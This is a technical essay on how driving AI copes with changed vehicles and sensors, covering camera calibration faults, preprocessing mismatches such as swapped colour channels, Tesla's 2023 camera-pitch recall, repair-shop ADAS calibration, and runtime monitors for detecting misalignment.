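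In March 2025, *Wayve’s latest data makes the case for generalizable AI driving* (James, 2025) reported the main published figure for a new vehicle, an eightfold improvement in performance after 100 hours of training data from that vehicle. EV Magazine's *Wayve Generalizable AI* repeats the figure and gives more detail about Wayve's move to the United States, where performance was weak at first and improved fivefold after 100 hours of local data.

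Neither article identifies the measure that improved eightfold or gives its starting value. If it was the distance between interventions by a safety driver, it might have risen from 5 km to 40 km or from 100 km to 800 km, and only the second would be impressive. The articles also don't say how the new vehicle's sensors differed from the old ones, or whether the improved model drove as well there as on Wayve's usual cars. If the comparison was with the base model on the same vehicle before further training, the figure also means that the base model drove much worse after the move, despite its varied training.

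In another example, Kendall says Wayve first drove a Nissan vehicle in Tokyo four months before journalists rode in it there. He credits the varied training data for this progress, but the country, the car and its sensors all changed at once.

"Zero-shot" can also refer to new places rather than new sensors. Ontario Teachers' Pension Plan, an investor in Wayve, says the company has driven zero-shot in more than 500 cities, meaning without fine-tuning for each city. Driving in a new city creates no input mismatch if the model was trained on the car's sensors.

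The self-driving truck developer Waabi (2026) announced in June that its Waabi Driver, trained to drive a Peterbilt 579 truck, had driven a Volvo VNL Autonomous on highways and city streets. The Volvo has different sensors, controls and physical characteristics. Waabi says it used no new recordings, simulation data or fine-tuning, and that the truck needed no human intervention from the first mile.

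If Waabi's account is accurate, this is the strongest example of zero-shot transfer between real vehicles described here. But Waabi gives no distance, number of drives or comparison with the Peterbilt on the same roads. The distance matters because even 100 km without an intervention would be compatible with an average of one every 33 km or so. Waabi also doesn't say how far the sensors had moved, or whether earlier training had included simulated sensors in other positions.

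### Separating the sensors from the vehicle

Neither company measured the effect of the sensor change alone. A new truck also steers, brakes and accelerates differently, which can make the result better or worse. *MVAdapt* (2026) reports that giving a policy information about a vehicle's physics considerably improved its driving of unfamiliar vehicles in CARLA. The policy's average driving score on these vehicles was above 60, but it did worse with an unusually large truck.

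Fitting the Volvo's sensors to the Peterbilt and driving the same routes could separate the two effects. The vehicle would be familiar, so any drop in performance would come from the sensors. Running both sets of sensors at once would give a cleaner open-loop comparison, because the traffic would be identical too.

A simulator makes it much easier to capture the same scenes with different camera sets. For *Understanding Cross-Rig Generalization in Automotive Perception* (2026), Bader, Eberhardt and colleagues rendered the same 115 scenes with 14 camera sets, on vehicles from a sports car to a fire engine. Five of the sets each change one property of a basic arrangement, such as rotation, position, field of view or the number of cameras.

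They also propose a way to calculate how different two camera sets are before anyone trains a model. For a camera in one set and a camera in the other, the difference is

C = λₜ · distance + λᵣ · angle + λ_f · difference in field of view

The λ values set how much each part counts. A program pairs up the cameras to minimize the average difference, then combines this average with a penalty for unequal numbers of cameras. If one car has eight cameras and the other has six, the penalty is 2/8 = 0.25. Bader and colleagues found that this measure reliably ranks transfers by difficulty. They tested it on detectors in simulation, and it does not predict which objects a driving policy will miss after the transfer.

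### Known changes and unnoticed faults

All the transfers in this section were planned, so engineers knew the sensors would change, could measure their new positions, and could test the car before relying on it. None of this is true when a bracket sags or a garage refits a camera at the wrong angle.

Warping depends entirely on the calibration record, so it does not correct for a camera that moves after calibration unless the software also updates the record, as openpilot does while driving. Suppose engineers have set up the warp correctly for the van's camera at 2.5 m, and the bracket then sags by one degree. The tyres of a car 30 m away move up in the image, from 83 to 66 pixels below the recorded horizon. The warp still multiplies this distance by 0.6, which puts the tyres at 40 pixels and makes the car seem 38 m away. A car 100 m away seems to be about 330 m away.

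Training on varied viewpoints might offer some protection, since one degree is well within the range of pitches VR-Drive was trained on, though that training used only matching extrinsics. A simple test would be to pitch the camera by one degree, keep the old extrinsics, and compare the result with a run that uses the correct ones.

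## Checks before the car drives

A sagging sensor bracket or a swapped pair of colour channels can stay in a car for months, so it is worth checking for such faults before anyone relies on the car. Good times to check are at a software release, at the end of the assembly line and during a visit to the garage.

### An input specification that software can read

Luxonis publishes the input format of its road model on a web page, which a programmer may never open. Developers can instead store the format in a file that stays with the model and have a program read it. Dakkak and colleagues built such a system, MLModelScope, for sharing trained networks. Its file for Inception-V3 lists the colour order, the order of the array's dimensions, the crop, the new size, the resizing method and the scaling values. MLModelScope then carries out these steps in the listed order, so the user writes no preprocessing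 code. Colleagues who tried it usually needed less than ten minutes to write the file and deploy a model.

The file that describes a driving policy's inputs should give the pixel format, the order of the cameras, the frame rate, the units of speed, the origin of the coordinates, the scale of lidar intensity, and the range of camera heights, angles and focal lengths in the training data. The car's software can compare much of this with its own settings at start-up. If the file gives a range of camera heights from 1.3 to 1.7 m and the calibration record gives 2.5 m, the software can keep the policy from driving the car.

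This check compares one record with another. It stops a policy from running on the wrong van, but it can't detect a camera that has tilted since the last calibration, because the record still contains the old angle. It also can't detect a mistake in the file, like the misprinted 225 in the documentation for the traffic light detector.

To check whether two programs prepare images identically, it is better to compare the images than the accuracy scores, which can barely change even when the images differ. When Dakkak and colleagues changed the order of number conversion and normalisation, the processed images changed, but none of the six networks gained or lost more than 0.02 percentage points of accuracy. This hardly supports their reason for insisting on listing the steps in order, which is that the order can have a significant impact on accuracy.

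### A channel swap that passes a shape check

In a reference-image check, developers run a few fixed images through the training program's preprocessing and store the output with the model. Before each release, they run the same images through the vehicle's code and compare the two outputs.

For example, a policy might take RGB images as input and convert each value x to x/127.5 − 1. One reference picture contains a patch of brake-light red (230, 40, 30), which the training program converts to 0.80, −0.69, −0.76. If an update to the camera software then starts delivering images in BGR order, the vehicle's code converts the same patch to −0.76, −0.69, 0.80.

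| Check | Training program | Vehicle after the update | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shape | 480 × 640 × 3 | 480 × 640 × 3 | Pass |
| Number type | 32-bit decimal | 32-bit decimal | Pass |
| Lowest, highest and average value | Same | Same | Pass |
| Grey patch, first channel | −0.14 | −0.10 | Pass, if the tolerance is 0.05 |
| Red patch, first channel | 0.80 | −0.76 | Fail |

Swapping the colour channels leaves the lowest, highest and average values the same because it moves numbers between channels without changing them. The check needs some tolerance because image decoders and resizing methods differ. A tolerance of 0.05 is about six brightness levels out of 255, and the swap changes the grey patch by less than that. A developer whose only reference frame showed a wet road on a cloudy day would therefore release the faulty version.

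Reference pictures should make each likely mistake obvious. Strong colours reveal swapped colour channels, and a ramp from black to white reveals a wrong value range or brightness curve. A different mark in each corner shows whether the code has mirrored, rotated or badly cropped the picture. A different number in each camera's picture shows whether cameras have been swapped.

Loading an image file into the vehicle's computer doesn't test the camera or the software that reads from it. The indoor robot's detector, for example, worked on image files but not on the live picture. To include the camera and its software in the test, a tester can hold a printed colour chart in front of the camera. The colour values will vary with the light, but under ordinary white light the red patch should still have its highest value in the red channel.

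### Finding the step that went wrong

A failed reference check shows that there is a fault but not where it is. To find it, developers can save the values in both programs after each preprocessing step (decoding, resizing and scaling) and after each layer of the network. The fault is in the first stage where the values differ. ML-EXray, a tool that Qiu and colleagues published in 2022, compares values this way.

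Such a comparison also distinguishes an input mismatch from the differences between chips and programs that *SysNoise* measured. If both programs feed the network identical arrays but its first layer gives different results, the cause is the chip or the program that runs the network, not the camera code.

A chip that calculates with 8-bit numbers produces slightly different results from the training computer at every layer, so requiring the two to match exactly is too strict. Developers have to measure the usual differences on a version they trust before they can recognise an unusual one.

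### Changing the input on purpose

A carmaker that buys a model from a supplier may not have the training program to compare with, but its testers can still change the input in a known way and check whether the output responds as it should. Software engineers call this metamorphic testing. Dwarakanath and colleagues recommend it for image classifiers because nobody expects a classifier to be right every time, so a single wrong answer doesn't prove there is a bug. More data won't fix a line of code that swaps two channels, but they say developers almost always blame a wrong answer on the training data and look for more.

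The method was evaluated on copies of two programs, one that reads handwritten digits and a ResNet that names objects, with one bug planted in each copy. The tests caught 71% of the bugs overall. They caught every bug in the digit reader, where all the bugs made the program read its labels from the wrong column, so they must have caught less than 71% of the bugs in the ResNet.

Several of these tests take too much computing time for a driving policy because they require retraining the network on altered data. The experiments took 163 days of computing time, even though Dwarakanath and colleagues used only a tenth of ResNet's small training set. Two of the ResNet tests work on a model that is already trained. In one, the tester multiplies every pixel by the same positive number, which should not change the output of a network that normalises each picture separately.

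A tester can check the channel order of a finished model by deliberately swapping red and blue. The model should get worse if the order was right, but if it gets better, the pipeline had already swapped the two channels. With Inception-V3, undoing the earlier swap would raise accuracy by 11 percentage points, a clear sign of the error. For a driving policy, the test scenes need to include traffic lights and brake lights.

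A similar geometric test is to rotate the images by one degree of yaw in software while leaving the calibration record unchanged. The planned path should turn by about a degree. If it turns the wrong way, somebody has probably confused left and right. If it hardly moves, the policy may be using its cameras very little. If the car has software that estimates the camera's angle during driving, a tester would have to switch it off first.

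### Replaying old drives

Developers can also replay raw sensor recordings through the old and new versions of the vehicle's software and compare the planned paths frame by frame. This is more sensitive than the usual open-loop score, which compares each path with the human driver's. If a release was meant to replace only the video decoder, nearly every path should stay where it was. A path that moves by 2 m needs an explanation, even if both paths look safe.

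Developers should look at the largest differences in the path rather than the average, which would hide the frames that matter. Suppose a recording has 10,000 frames, and a red light determines the plan in 50 of them. If a channel swap moves the path by 10 m in those 50 frames and by 1 cm in the rest, the average difference is only 6 cm.

Replay can miss a color-channel swap in two cases. If a company stored its recordings after converting them to RGB, the replay skips the conversion, which may be the faulty step. If the swap has been in the car since the first release, the old and new versions agree, and only a comparison with the training program would reveal it.

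### Why acceptable driving is too weak a test

A driving test alone can miss these errors, because even a correctly configured policy sometimes fails and the pass mark has to allow for that. Suppose a release test has 200 scenes and a pass mark of 95%, and the policy normally fails four scenes. With red and blue swapped, it also drives through a red light in three others. It still passes 193 scenes, or 96.5%, and is released. The reference-image check would have detected the swap at the first red patch.

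Driving tests also let the policy compensate for input errors, for example through steering feedback. Dakkak and colleagues describe preprocessing mistakes as potential "silent errors", which leave most results correct but make a few wrong. A test based on the overall success rate is poor at finding them.

Driving tests are still necessary after these checks. Matching numbers mean only that the car prepares its images the same way the training program did, and a policy can drive badly even with perfect input.

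### Tesla's tilted cameras

Reference images loaded from a file can't show whether a camera points the wrong way, so the factory should check that. Tesla's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 23V-489* (2023), filed with the US road safety regulator NHTSA, describes what happened when faulty cars got through the factory's checks.

On 23 May 2023, Tesla began investigating a rise in the number of new cars whose forward-facing cameras were pitched outside the specification. On 7 July, it decided to recall 1,337 Model S, Model X and Model Y cars built between January and July, and estimated that 80% of them had the defect. The defect could make automatic emergency braking, forward collision warning and lane keeping assist unavailable, and the car would not alert the driver.

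Tesla knew of no crashes, injuries or deaths. It had received 83 warranty claims and two field reports that might be related. Even if each came from a different faulty car, they covered only about 8% of the faulty cars. The cars were less than six months old, so more complaints might have followed, but relying on owners to report the problem would have been a slow way to find it.

Tesla identified the affected cars partly from "onboard camera pitch angle data". The cars had therefore been measuring the angle that was wrong, but they had no step that turned the measurement into a warning.

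The filing doesn't give the cause of the error, its size in degrees, or whether the software switched the functions off because it had detected a bad angle or they failed in some other way. Switching them off would be better, since a car that relies on wrong distances can brake too late or for no reason. But a driver who doesn't know that emergency braking is off may still count on it, which Tesla identifies as the safety risk.

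Owners could have their cameras inspected and adjusted for free. The work takes less than 20 minutes, according to Tesla's customer notice *Forward-Facing Camera Pitch Adjustment*. In the factory, Tesla narrowed the permitted range of pitch angles and began inspecting, before delivery, any car whose camera angle had not yet been confirmed. The narrower range suggests that the old one allowed angles too close to the limit of what the software could handle.

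The flat-road formula shows roughly how narrow such a range has to be. To keep the distance error below 10% at 50 m with a camera 1.5 m high, the pitch must be within 0.17 degrees of its nominal value. At 100 m, the limit is half that. If a camera bracket is 10 cm long and one end sits half a millimetre too high, the camera tilts by 0.29 degrees, and a car 50 m away seems to be 60 m away.

These limits apply to software that relies on the camera's nominal angle. A car that measures its camera's pitch and corrects for it can accept a wider range of mounting angles, as long as the measurement error is small.

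### After a new windscreen

On many cars, the forward camera sits behind the windscreen on a bracket attached to the glass, so replacing the glass moves the camera. A technician then has to recalibrate it. In a static calibration, the car stands in front of printed targets at measured positions. In a dynamic calibration, the technician drives the car while its software calculates the camera's angles.

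Safelite, a large US windscreen company, states in *Why You Should Never Skip ADAS Calibration After a Windshield Replacement* that every replacement on a car with advanced driver-assistance systems (ADAS) includes a calibration check. In August 2026, CBS News reported in *Safelite windshield replacement error knocked out a car's safety features* on a driver who, unlike the owners of the recalled Teslas, knew that something was wrong. She paid nearly $500 to have the features restored. Safelite refused to reimburse her at first, and she recovered the money after turning to the station's consumer team.

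The best available figures on how often problems follow repairs to driver-assistance features come from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a US research body. Its *Crash avoidance features improve safety but complicate repairs* (2023) covers nearly 500 owners who had their front crash prevention, blind spot detection or driver-assistance cameras repaired. About half had problems with the features afterwards, rising to about two thirds when the repair included a new windscreen and nearly three quarters when it followed crash damage.

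People whose repair included calibration reported more problems than those whose repair did not. IIHS takes this as a sign that garages struggle with calibration, which may be right. But the calibrated cars probably had worse faults to begin with, because garages calibrate when a sensor has been removed or is already misbehaving.

*Consumer experiences with crash avoidance feature repairs* (Mueller, Cicchino and colleagues, 2024), the journal version of the survey, gives a better comparison. It reports that problems were more common after work by independent garages than by dealers, although both calibrated about equally often. The quality of the calibration may explain the difference, but so may the age of the cars or the type of damage.

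All these figures depend on what owners noticed. Autobody News' *IIHS Research Scientist* points out that a survey of this kind can't establish how widespread the problem is. Some of the reported problems may have had nothing to do with a sensor's aim, and an owner who didn't notice that their camera was one degree off would have reported no problem.

Few garages do the calibration themselves. Wang, Zhang and Wu (2026), in *Assessing Technician Capacity for ADAS Services in the Collision Repair Industry*, interviewed owners and managers of 304 US body shops. Of these shops, 65% sent calibration to an outside contractor and 12.5% did it in-house. Most (76%) had no specialist in driver assistance. Most did their own electronic scans before and after a repair, but a scan only reads faults that the car has recorded. If the car hasn't recorded a fault for a tilted camera, the scan won't show the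 problem, much as a shape check won't detect swapped channels in an array.

Calibration also can't always compensate for a badly made part. *Even One Degree Can Cause ADAS Failure* (2017), from the repairer-training organisation I-CAR, points to an IIHS study and warns that incorrectly made replacement parts can affect driver assistance.

### One Altima in four states

Track tests, unlike surveys, can show how a badly calibrated car drives. Ascential's *The importance of ADAS calibration for collision prevention and road safety* (2025) reports such tests on a 2024 Nissan Altima with a forward camera and radar. The same car was tested as it came from normal use, with its sensors disturbed and not recalibrated, after a poor calibration, and after a calibration that followed the manufacturer's instructions.

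| State of the car | Lane alert distance, right side | Car target | Closest distance to pedestrian dummy |
|---|---|---|---|
| As driven for 12,900 miles | 20 cm | Always stopped | 0.5 m on average, with some hits |
| Disturbed, no recalibration | No alert | Always hit | Always hit |
| Poor calibration | 9 cm | Always stopped | 1.5 m |
| Good calibration | 19 cm | Always stopped | 1.3 m |

The clearest result came from the disturbed car, which gave no lane alerts and never braked for the car target. Its camera had moved slightly and its radar had moved in its mounting, so the tests can't show which of the two disabled the braking. There is also little reason to expect an end-to-end driving policy to respond the same way, since it might keep driving using wrong distances.

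Poor calibration made much less difference than Ascential's conclusions suggest. The poorly calibrated car also avoided every collision, and it stopped slightly further from the pedestrian than the well-calibrated one. Its alerts were less consistent, and its lane alert on the right came later, which Ascential attributes to a yaw error.

According to Autobody News' *Testing Indicates ADAS May Also ‘Drift’ or Need Calibration After Normal Use*, the untouched Altima hit the target in four of seven tests. These were presumably pedestrian tests, since it always stopped for the car target. Brunno Moretti, who runs Ascential's driver-assistance business, infers that a year of potholes had shifted the brackets. That is possible, but nobody had tested the Altima when it was new, and it may equally have left the factory with a mediocre calibration. IIHS's sister organisation found that Subaru and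 Honda systems reduced insurance claims by an amount that stayed almost constant in cars more than five years old, which is hard to reconcile with rapid drift in most vehicles.

Ascential sells calibration equipment and services, and it tested only one car. Its white paper lists a minimum distance of 13.71 feet for the disturbed car in tests where that car hit the car target every time, so that column can't simply be the gap between bumper and target. The paper also repeats a claim that a sensor one degree off could be aimed several feet off target at 50 feet or more. One degree is an error of about 10 inches at 50 feet, and the error doesn't reach three feet until about 170 feet.

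Moretti's account of the poor calibrations is still useful because it describes what he says garages really do: working outdoors or on uneven floors, setting the target off-centre, using a garage door as the flat plate for the radar, or leaving the fuel tank part-empty when the instructions require a full one. The fuel level matters because weight tilts the car. On a car with 2.8 m between its axles, raising or lowering only the rear by 5 cm pitches every sensor by about one degree.

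Altered suspension can have the same effect after the garage has finished. McCarthy and Deans (2023), in a review for New Zealand's transport agency, found that changing a car's ride height alters the performance of driver assistance, though small changes had no effect. The result for small changes fits the flat-road formula if the whole car rises evenly, since raising a 1.5 m camera by 5 cm shortens estimated distances by only about 3%. Raising only one end also tilts the camera, which can cause larger errors.

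TÜV Rheinland's *Advanced driver assistance systems not always reliable in long term operation* projects around 790,000 "risk events" in the European Union in 2029 from weakened lane keeping alone. Wear, damage and missing calibration after windscreen replacement all contribute. The projection, made with the British Transport Research Laboratory, counts risky moments rather than crashes and does not separate misaligned cameras from the other causes.

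### What US law requires

Ascential wrote in 2025 that no specific federal law required garages to recalibrate driver-assistance systems after a repair. Tesla conducted its recall under the general rules on safety defects, and the filing cites no technical standard that the cars violated.

eCFR's *Standard No. 127; Automatic emergency braking systems for light vehicles* sets performance requirements for emergency braking, but carmakers do not have to meet them yet. According to the summary of the rule in Federal Register's *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards Automatic Emergency Braking Systems for Light Vehicles* (2024), a car must detect malfunctions of its emergency braking and notify the driver of any that take it below the minimum performance. The same applies if the system reduces its own performance below that level, including when the cause is an obstructed sensor.

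A fault like Tesla's appears to fall under this duty, because unavailable emergency braking can't meet any minimum. A tilted camera is a harder case, because the car can warn the driver only if its software can detect that the angle is wrong. Mud on a lens is easier to detect than a clear picture from a slightly wrong direction. The standard also covers only emergency braking, so it would not require a warning about a yaw error that affects only lane keeping.

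The original rule applies to vehicles built from 1 September 2029. In late November 2026, NHTSA announced a proposed delay in *Trump’s Transportation Department Extends Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate by Two Years*. *Feds Want to Delay Critical Automatic Emergency Braking Tech in New Cars* (Perez, 2026) gives the new date as 1 September 2031 and quotes the agency's head, Jonathan Morrison, as saying the technology had not progressed as much as expected. If the delay takes effect, the standard, including the warning that the recalled Teslas lacked, will apply only to cars built from that date.

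## Detecting a mismatch while the car is driving

While a car is driving, its software has to detect a moved camera or a wrong data format from whatever the car passes, without a printed target or a reference image. It can check how the scene moves, whether two sensors agree, how confident the model is, or what the input looks like. Each check misses faults that another would catch.

### What image motion reveals

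When a car drives straight ahead, everything fixed to the ground appears to move away from one spot in the image, which marks the direction of travel. If the camera points exactly that way, the spot is at the image centre. Otherwise, its distance from the centre gives the camera's angles:

tan(yaw) = horizontal distance / f

tan(pitch) = vertical distance / f

With a focal length f of 1000 pixels, one degree of tilt moves the spot by 17.5 pixels, so if the spot is 17.5 pixels above the centre, the camera points one degree down.

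The lane lines of a straight road also meet at this spot, so software can find it in a single picture. *Extrinsic Camera Calibration*, an online tutorial, calculates yaw and pitch from the spot's position and assumes that roll is zero. Roll has to be assumed because rolling the camera about the direction of travel doesn't move the spot.

Even a gentle bend distorts the measurement. Suppose a car drives at 20 m/s around a bend with a radius of 1.1 km, so that it turns by one degree per second. At ten frames per second, the turn shifts the image sideways by 1.75 pixels per frame. For objects 50 m away, this moves the point from which the image appears to expand by 44 pixels, and software that treats the road as straight would report a yaw error of 2.5 degrees.

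The spot also says nothing about the camera's height h. For that, software can use the speed at which the road moves through the picture. If the car drives at speed v, a road point y pixels below the horizon moves down by

v · y² / (f · h) pixels per second

When a car drives at 20 m/s, a point on the road 100 pixels below the horizon moves down the image at 133 pixels per second if the camera is 1.5 m high and at 80 if it is 2.5 m high. But the higher camera would also record 133 pixels per second if the car drove at 33 m/s. The images give only the ratio of speed to height, so the software needs the car's speed from another source, such as the wheels, to work out the camera's height.

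Some products do not estimate camera height. Mapbox, which makes navigation software, describes a calibration that works out camera angles from the vanishing point but uses a default height of 1.3 m unless an app supplies a value. If a van's camera were at 2.5 m and the software used the default, the flat-road formula would put everything at about half its true distance.

Lidars don't have this problem because they measure distance directly. NVIDIA's *Lidar Self-Calibration* fits a plane to the ground near the car to find the lidar's roll, pitch and height. It then compares the lidar's motion with the car's to find yaw and a second estimate of pitch. A disagreement between the two pitch estimates can reveal an error in one of them.

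NVIDIA's *Feature-based Camera Self-Calibration* describes this kind of measurement as necessary for cameras, because holding a lane requires such accurate pitch and yaw that relying on the factory calibration alone is unrealistic.

### openpilot's live calibration

openpilot's driving network estimates the car's motion as well as its path, and the calibration program uses such estimates of camera motion. If the camera seems to move forward at 20 m/s and sideways at 0.35 m/s, it is probably yawed by one degree, since cars don't normally slide sideways.

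comma.ai's tests of the program, reprinted in Qodo's *Testing Camera-Odometry Calibration Implementation in OpenPilot*, show its main rules. The program ignores measurements from slow driving and from turns, and it collects the rest in blocks. It accepts uncertain measurements until it has the minimum number of blocks, and rejects them after that. If a new block then differs from the earlier ones by more than a set limit in pitch or yaw, the program discards the old blocks and starts again. A change of 90% of the limit does not trigger a restart.

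openpilot refuses to engage until the first calibration is complete. It also refuses if the camera's angles are outside the accepted range, and it then displays the measured pitch and yaw and tells the owner to remount the device. If the angles become invalid while openpilot is driving, it tells the driver to take control immediately and disengages after about three seconds unless the problem clears. An acceleration above 40 m/s² triggers the same response, because it suggests that the device has fallen off the windscreen.

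This calibration misses camera roll and sideways shifts. According to comma.ai's *selfdrive.locationd package*, the program assumes zero roll and does not correct the image for it. A camera mounted 20 cm off-centre still points in the same direction, so the spot in the image doesn't move. The company's setup guide, *comma four*, tells owners to centre the mount on the windscreen because otherwise the car will not centre itself in the lane.

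The calibration also detects format errors poorly. Engineers at comma.ai have four times filled the edges of the network's input differently in the car than in training. This mismatch makes the network perform worse without changing the direction in which the road moves.

Comparing the network's estimate of the car's speed with the measured speed can reveal at least one format error, a doubled frame rate, which halves the apparent speed. openpilot has a related check. It does not engage when the network's speed estimate for a moving car is very uncertain, and it displays the difference between the estimate and the measured speed.

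Tesla's cars also calibrate their cameras on the road, but Tesla's *Calibrating Cameras* tells owners to clear the old calibration themselves if a camera has shifted, for example after a windscreen replacement. This works only if somebody knows about the shift. Tessie's *APP_w145_camSelfCalIssue*, a third-party listing, describes a Tesla alert for sudden spikes in a camera's roll, pitch or yaw, which may mean the camera is loose. According to the listing, the car shows the driver no message, much like the cars in Tesla's 2023 recall.

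### Comparing a camera with a lidar

A car with a camera and a lidar can project the lidar's points into the camera image and check whether the two match. For example, the image should have an edge where the side of a lorry ends in the point cloud. *Cal or No Cal?* (Tahiraj, Swadiryus and colleagues, 2025) describes an early method that compares such edges and then tries small changes to the extrinsics. If the changes improve the match, the calibration record is probably wrong.

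Their own method uses two small networks, one for the image and one for the projected lidar depths. They train the networks to produce similar features at each point in the image when the sensors are aligned and different features when they are not. They create the misaligned examples by adding rotation and position errors to KITTI recordings. A third network uses the features to classify the sensors as aligned or misaligned. The system runs six times faster than the existing method it was compared with, and its model is 42% smaller.

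A yes-or-no check for a mismatch is less ambitious than calculating new extrinsics, but it avoids changing extrinsics that were right. A wrong focal length can make the lidar points miss their objects in much the same way as a moved camera, and software that corrects only extrinsics may then adjust those instead of the focal length.

If all the training recordings come from one car, these networks could also memorise that car's usual sensor arrangement instead of comparing the two sensors. *SynCalib* (2026) addresses such shortcuts with synthetic data in which the extrinsics can be varied.

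Comparing camera and lidar data doesn't reveal which sensor has moved, because turning the lidar three degrees one way produces the same disagreement as turning the camera three degrees the other way. *FlowCalib* (Tahiraj, Wittal and Lienkamp, 2026) shows that four detectors that combine both sensors lost much more performance when the lidar was misaligned than when the camera was. Recalibration software usually learns to correct the lidar's points, so if the camera has moved, the correction leaves both sensors misaligned.

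*FlowCalib* therefore checks the lidar on its own. When the car drives 10 m straight ahead, a parked car should come 10 m closer without moving sideways. If the lidar is yawed by one degree, the parked car also appears to move 17 cm to the side. A network uses this sideways motion across many points to detect which of the three angles is wrong. Tahiraj and colleagues tested the method on nuScenes with added errors of 0.5 to 5 degrees. They removed moving objects using the dataset's labels, which a car on the road doesn't have, so the method may work less well there.

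Checking each sensor against the car's motion can also detect a shift that the sensors share. If a roof rack carrying both the camera and the lidar tilts by one degree, the two still agree with each other, so comparing them won't reveal the tilt.

Calculating the right correction is difficult when the error is large. *Native-Domain Cross-Attention for Camera-LiDAR Extrinsic Calibration Under Large Initial Perturbations* (2026) reports that, for starting errors of 10 degrees and 50 cm, its method succeeded 88% of the time by the looser of two measures and 41% by the stricter one. A loose bracket rarely causes an error that large, but the gap between the two success rates is a reason to check any automatic correction before using it.

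### A statistical test of the model's confidence

Geometry and lidar comparisons reveal little about colours. *KS(conf)* (Sun and Lampert, 2018) proposes a test that uses only a network's confidence, the score it gives to its chosen answer. The test works with a network that has already been trained and doesn't require knowing in advance what might go wrong.

While an expert makes sure that everything is set up correctly, the software records the network's confidence on many images. Later, it collects a batch of m new images and replaces each confidence z with F(z), the share of recorded confidences that are lower. If nothing has changed, these shares are spread evenly between 0 and 1. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic is the largest gap between the batch and an even spread:

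KS = largest value of |share of the batch with F(z) ≤ p − p|, for any p from 0 to 1

The alarm goes off when KS exceeds a threshold θ. If α is the accepted probability of a false alarm per test, then

θ ≈ √(−ln(α/2) / 2m)

With 100 images and a false alarm rate of one in 10,000 tests, θ is 0.22. Normally, about 50 of the 100 new confidences fall below the recorded median. If 75 do, the gap is 0.25 and the alarm goes off. With 1,000 images, θ falls to 0.07, so 58% below the median is enough to set off the alarm.

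Sun and Lampert tried the test on five networks that name objects in photographs. It easily detected pictures turned upside down or rotated by 90, 180 or 270 degrees, and it detected swapped red and blue channels at what they call moderate batch sizes. The threshold formula suggests that, at the same false-alarm rate, detecting a change that produces a gap of 0.2 takes about 120 images, a gap of 0.1 takes about 500, and a gap of 0.05 takes about 2,000. At ten frames a second, that is 12 seconds, 50 seconds and a little over three minutes.

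Networks can become more confident when the input is wrong, so a simpler alarm that goes off whenever average confidence is low can miss the problem. The networks were more confident overall when shown photographs of bobcats, a category they had not learned. The test for low average confidence missed the bobcats every time, while KS(conf) detected them every time with batches of 1,000. One large network always labelled random black and white pixels "window screen" and was more confident about them than about real photographs.

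To use the test in a car, engineers need a suitable score and a correct reference. The 2022 openpilot network gave each candidate path a confidence value, which could serve as the score, but a policy that outputs a single path may not have a suitable score. If engineers record the reference after a software update has swapped red and blue, the test treats swapped images as normal, and the alarm may go off only when somebody fixes the fault.

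### Faults that the model ignores

KS(conf) did not detect mirrored images. All five networks gave almost the same confidences for them as for the originals, probably because their training had included flipped pictures. This does no harm when a network only has to classify an image as a dog, but a driving model has to distinguish left from right.

An alarm based on a model's outputs can't detect a change that leaves those outputs the same. AD-MLP is the extreme case because it has no camera input, so moving a camera can't change its plan. VAD does respond to its images, but blanking them added only 9 cm to its L2 error on nuScenes, so an alarm would have little change to detect.

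Rare scenes cause a similar problem. Suppose swapped colours change a policy's confidence only at traffic lights, which appear in 2% of frames. The gap can then be at most 0.02. The test needs about 12,000 images to reach its threshold, and the car might drive through a red light before then.

### Checking the input itself

A monitor that examines the images directly doesn't depend on what the driving model uses. The simplest version tracks average colours. With the colours from the earlier channel-swap calculation, a picture that is 30% clear blue sky and 70% grey road has an average blue about 37 levels higher than its average red. Swapping the channels makes the average red about 37 levels higher instead.

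Under a grey sky, the difference is only a few levels, and an orange sunset can reverse it even when the picture is correct, so the monitor has to average over many drives in different weather. That delay is acceptable for a fault that would otherwise last for months, but not for one that endangers the car on its first trip. Average colours also can't reveal a mirrored picture, because mirroring only rearranges the pixels.

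SelfOracle, which Andrea Stocco and colleagues introduced in 2020, looks for unfamiliar images. It uses an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image to a small set of numbers and then tries to rebuild it. An autoencoder trained on normal driving usually rebuilds familiar roads well and unfamiliar images badly, so a large difference between the original and the rebuilt image triggers an alarm. A nearly black image or a strong colour cast should trigger it. One degree of camera tilt probably won't, because bumps and slopes shift the training images by as much.

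A monitor that flags unfamiliar images could raise an alarm at the first snowfall, even in a correctly configured car that drives well in snow. Later monitors from Stocco's group examine the driving model instead, for example by measuring which parts of the image influence it or how much several copies of it disagree. They are more relevant to whether the car will make a mistake, but they again miss changes in anything the model ignores. Tahiraj and colleagues take another approach in *Cal or No Cal?*, training one network to detect blur, noise and misalignment by comparing camera and lidar inputs.

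Checking image motion can reveal some faults that checks of colours and confidence miss. When a car turns left, the scene ahead moves to the right, but in a mirrored picture it moves to the left. Comparing this motion with the car's rotation sensor would reveal the mirroring in the first bend. Swapped side cameras are detectable even on a straight road, because buildings should move from right to left through the left camera's picture and from left to right through the right camera's.

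The table lists the faults each monitor should detect. Only the confidence test's results for swapped and mirrored images were measured; the other entries follow from how the monitors work.

| Fault | Image motion | Camera–lidar comparison | Confidence test | Average colours | Autoencoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Camera yawed by 1° | Yes | Perhaps | Unlikely | No | Unlikely |
| Camera and lidar tilted together | Yes | No | Unlikely | No | Unlikely |
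| Camera 20 cm to one side | No | Perhaps | Unlikely | No | Unlikely |
| Red and blue swapped | No | Unlikely | Yes, with enough images | Yes, over many drives | Perhaps |
| Mirrored picture | Yes, in bends | Probably | No | No | Unlikely |
| Frames at twice the rate | Yes, if speed is known | No | Unlikely | No | No |

### Counting false alarms

A false alarm rate of one in 10,000 tests can still produce many false alarms across a fleet. At ten frames a second, a monitor that tests batches of 100 frames runs 360 tests an hour. A correctly configured car would then have a false alarm about every 28 hours of driving. If 100,000 such cars each drive for an hour a day, they run 36 million tests and raise about 3,600 false alarms a day.

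If 100 of those cars had a fault and the monitor detected all of them, fewer than 3% of the cars it flagged that day would be faulty. Sun and Lampert warn that people ignore or switch off a test that annoys them with false alarms.

Making false alarms rare requires only a moderate increase in the threshold or the batch size. Limiting the whole fleet to one false alarm a day requires lowering α to one in 36 million. For batches of 100 frames, that raises θ from 0.22 to 0.30. Alternatively, the monitor can keep θ at 0.22 and use batches of about 190 frames.

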